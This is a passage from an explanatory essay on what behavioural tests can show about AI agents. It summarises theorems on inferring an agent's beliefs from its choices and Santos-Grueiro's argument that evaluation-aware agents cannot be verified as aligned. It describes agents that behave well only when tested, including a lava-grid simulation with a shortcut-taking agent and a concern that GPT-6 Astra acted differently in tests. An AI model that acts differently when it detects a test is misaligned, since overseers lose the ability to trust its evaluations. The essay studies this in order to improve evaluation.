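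The paper's Theorem 1 covers changes of this kind, in which the agent knows that something has fixed a variable at a particular value. An evaluator can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision does better even in the least favourable case. For the medical AI, ruling out treatment 0 would require

P₁(high, works) > P₀(high, works) + P₀(not high),

where P₁ and P₀ are shares of all patients under treatments 1 and 0. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the evaluator can't rule it out. Ruling out treatment 1 fails by an even larger margin.

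The inequality can also be used to identify cases where prediction works. Among patients with high blood pressure, treatment 1 works for 100% and treatment 0 for 50%. If h is the share of patients with high blood pressure, the inequality becomes h > 0.5h + (1 − h), which holds when h is above two thirds. An evaluator could then be certain that the AI would prescribe treatment 1 to the new patients. In general, an agent's choice is easier to predict when the new situation was common in the old environment and one option was clearly better in that situation. Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range.

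Theorem 3 concerns an agent that learns that something about the environment has changed but not how, for example that a different hospital has different patients. Under the same assumptions about grounding and competence, an evaluator cannot rule out any decision, because for any two options, the first looks better under one world model that fits the record and the second looks better under another.

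Telling the agent more about the new environment helps, but not always enough. In another version of the example, the AI learns that 90% of its new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% before. For patients with high blood pressure, the advantage it expects from treatment 1 must then be at least −55 points, which still doesn't rule out either treatment.

Theorem 5 is about whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, where a decision is fair to a person if they would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another gender. Suppose that 70% of the people in one group do well after a decision. In the agent's world model, the share of that group who would have done well as members of the other group could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the difference could be anywhere from −70 to +30 points. Whatever the starting percentage, this range is 100 points wide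 and includes zero. No record of behaviour can therefore show that a grounded agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are nearly fair. Evaluators can still measure whether the two groups get different results, since that requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs.

All these results assume an ideal agent, but Bellot and colleagues show that weaker versions still hold if the agent is slightly less than ideal. If the agent's beliefs about the old environment may be off by up to 10 percentage points, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −40 to about −55 points. It falls to −64 points if the agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with a good test result at least 90% of the time. If nothing connects the agent's goal to the measured one, the range covers every possible value, and the evaluator again faces the problem of unknown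 goals.

The theorems cover every world model that fits the data, including very odd ones. Knowledge of how the environment works can exclude some of them. For example, a doctor who knew that blood pressure has no effect on whether either treatment works, and could assume that the AI knows this too, could conclude that the second drug would not change the AI's choice. The evaluator can also give the AI simulated patients who take the drug and see what it prescribes, but this test works only if the AI treats them like real patients.

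### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may treat simulated patients differently from real ones. AISI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently in its tests because it noticed signs of a simulation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the instructions, even if the agent doesn't understand that it is in a test.

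Santos-Grueiro argues that tests of behaviour can't establish whether such an agent is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended everywhere. The argument has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees the agent in only a limited set of situations.
2. The agents under consideration may respond to signals correlated with being tested.
3. They include two agents that act identically in every situation the evaluation can produce and differently in some situation outside it.

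The evaluation therefore can't distinguish those two agents. The evaluator follows the same procedure with both, and by the third premise both respond in the same way, so each possible record is equally likely with either agent, which makes them observationally equivalent.

The first premise is true of any evaluation that people can carry out. The second is plausible, since tests and real work usually differ in some visible way. The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which already contains the conclusion. This premise can hold even if neither agent recognises tests. For example, two agents that differ only on long tasks satisfy it if the evaluation has only short ones.

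Drawing test tasks at random from real work is the usual way to find an agent's failures. It can reveal that an agent fails on long tasks, for example, because some of the tasks drawn will be long. This method doesn't work for failures that depend on whether the agent sees signs of testing, because the agent may behave differently on the same tasks once they are part of a test.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents cross a grid that contains lava. In the tests, guardrails always line the bridge. In real use, they are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails:

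| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. The agents are indistinguishable in the tests, and the second fails in use about as often as the guardrails are missing. An agent that needs guardrails to find its way would also do well in the tests and badly without them, so bad results in use don't show that an agent was hiding anything. Santos-Grueiro designed the agents to behave this way, so the simulation illustrates the argument but can't show how common such agents are.

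### Which agents can we exclude?

Whether the third premise holds depends on which agents are possible. If we allow every conceivable policy, it holds, because for any agent we can define another that behaves the same in the tests and differently elsewhere. But evaluators test agents produced by a particular kind of training, which may not produce pairs like this. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the set of possible agents is rich enough to include them, arguing that a limited number of observations is rarely enough to identify a system as complex as a large language model. He presents the theorem as conditional on this assumption and doesn't claim that verification is always impossible.

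One reply is that we can judge some kinds of agent more likely than others before testing. Suppose we give an agent a 90% chance of being careful everywhere, a 9% chance of being careless everywhere and a 1% chance of being careful only in tests. If it passes tests that a careless agent would certainly fail, the probability that it is careful everywhere rises to 90/91, or 98.9%. Testing has helped by ruling out that the agent is careless everywhere. But the probability that it is careful only in tests has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, and further tests of the same kind will not change it. The 90 to 1 ratio between the two remaining possibilities came from our initial judgement, so that judgement needs its own support.

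Knowledge of the agent's training could give some reason to expect an agent that is always careful rather than one that is careful only in tests, or the reverse. If the training runs contained the same signals as the tests, both kinds of agent would have earned the same rewards, so the training gives no reason to expect one more than the other. If many training runs lacked those signals, and careless behaviour in them reliably reduced the agent's reward, an agent that was careful only in tests would have done worse. Developers can judge which of these is true much better than outside evaluators can. One might also argue that an agent with a single way of behaving is simpler than one with two. Armstrong and Mindermann's work is a reason for caution about such arguments, although their result concerns separating goals from planning, not agents that respond to tests.

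Evidence from inside the model could also distinguish agents that behave alike. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, might find that a model responds internally to signs of a test and that this affects its actions. Santos-Grueiro considers this a possible solution but sees an open problem in showing that an internal feature reflects dependable good behaviour rather than a habit specific to tests. Training with more human feedback doesn't avoid the difficulty, because that feedback also covers behaviour in only a limited set of situations.

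Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and use, based on how much information it has about which of the two it is in. A closely related calculation uses guesses. Suppose that half of all runs are tests and that the best possible guess, using everything the agent can see, is right 60% of the time. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most

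2 × 60% − 100% = 20 percentage points.

If the best guess about whether a run is a test or real is right only half the time, the agent has no usable information about which it is in and must behave the same in both. If the best guess is right 90% of the time, the rate at which the agent takes an action could differ by as much as 80 percentage points between tests and real runs. Even a 20-point difference is large for rare but serious actions, because the agent could take such an action in none of its tests and a fifth of its real runs.

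Asking a model to guess whether it is being tested shows what it reports, while the limit depends on the best guess anyone could make from the same information. A model that guesses poorly may therefore still have useful clues. A model that guesses well could behave differently in tests, but it could also recognise every test and act the same. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, evaluators have to vary the signal while keeping the task the same, for example by removing the guardrails in the lava simulation. They can do this only for signals they have thought of.

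Records of real use provide evidence that tests can't, because they include the situations in which an agent that is careful only in tests would behave differently. If evaluators check 3,000 randomly chosen real runs and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than about 0.1% of such runs. This assumes that the checks would catch any violation and that the agent can't tell which runs people will check. Evaluators can collect this evidence only after the agent is in use, which may be too late if a single violation could do serious harm.
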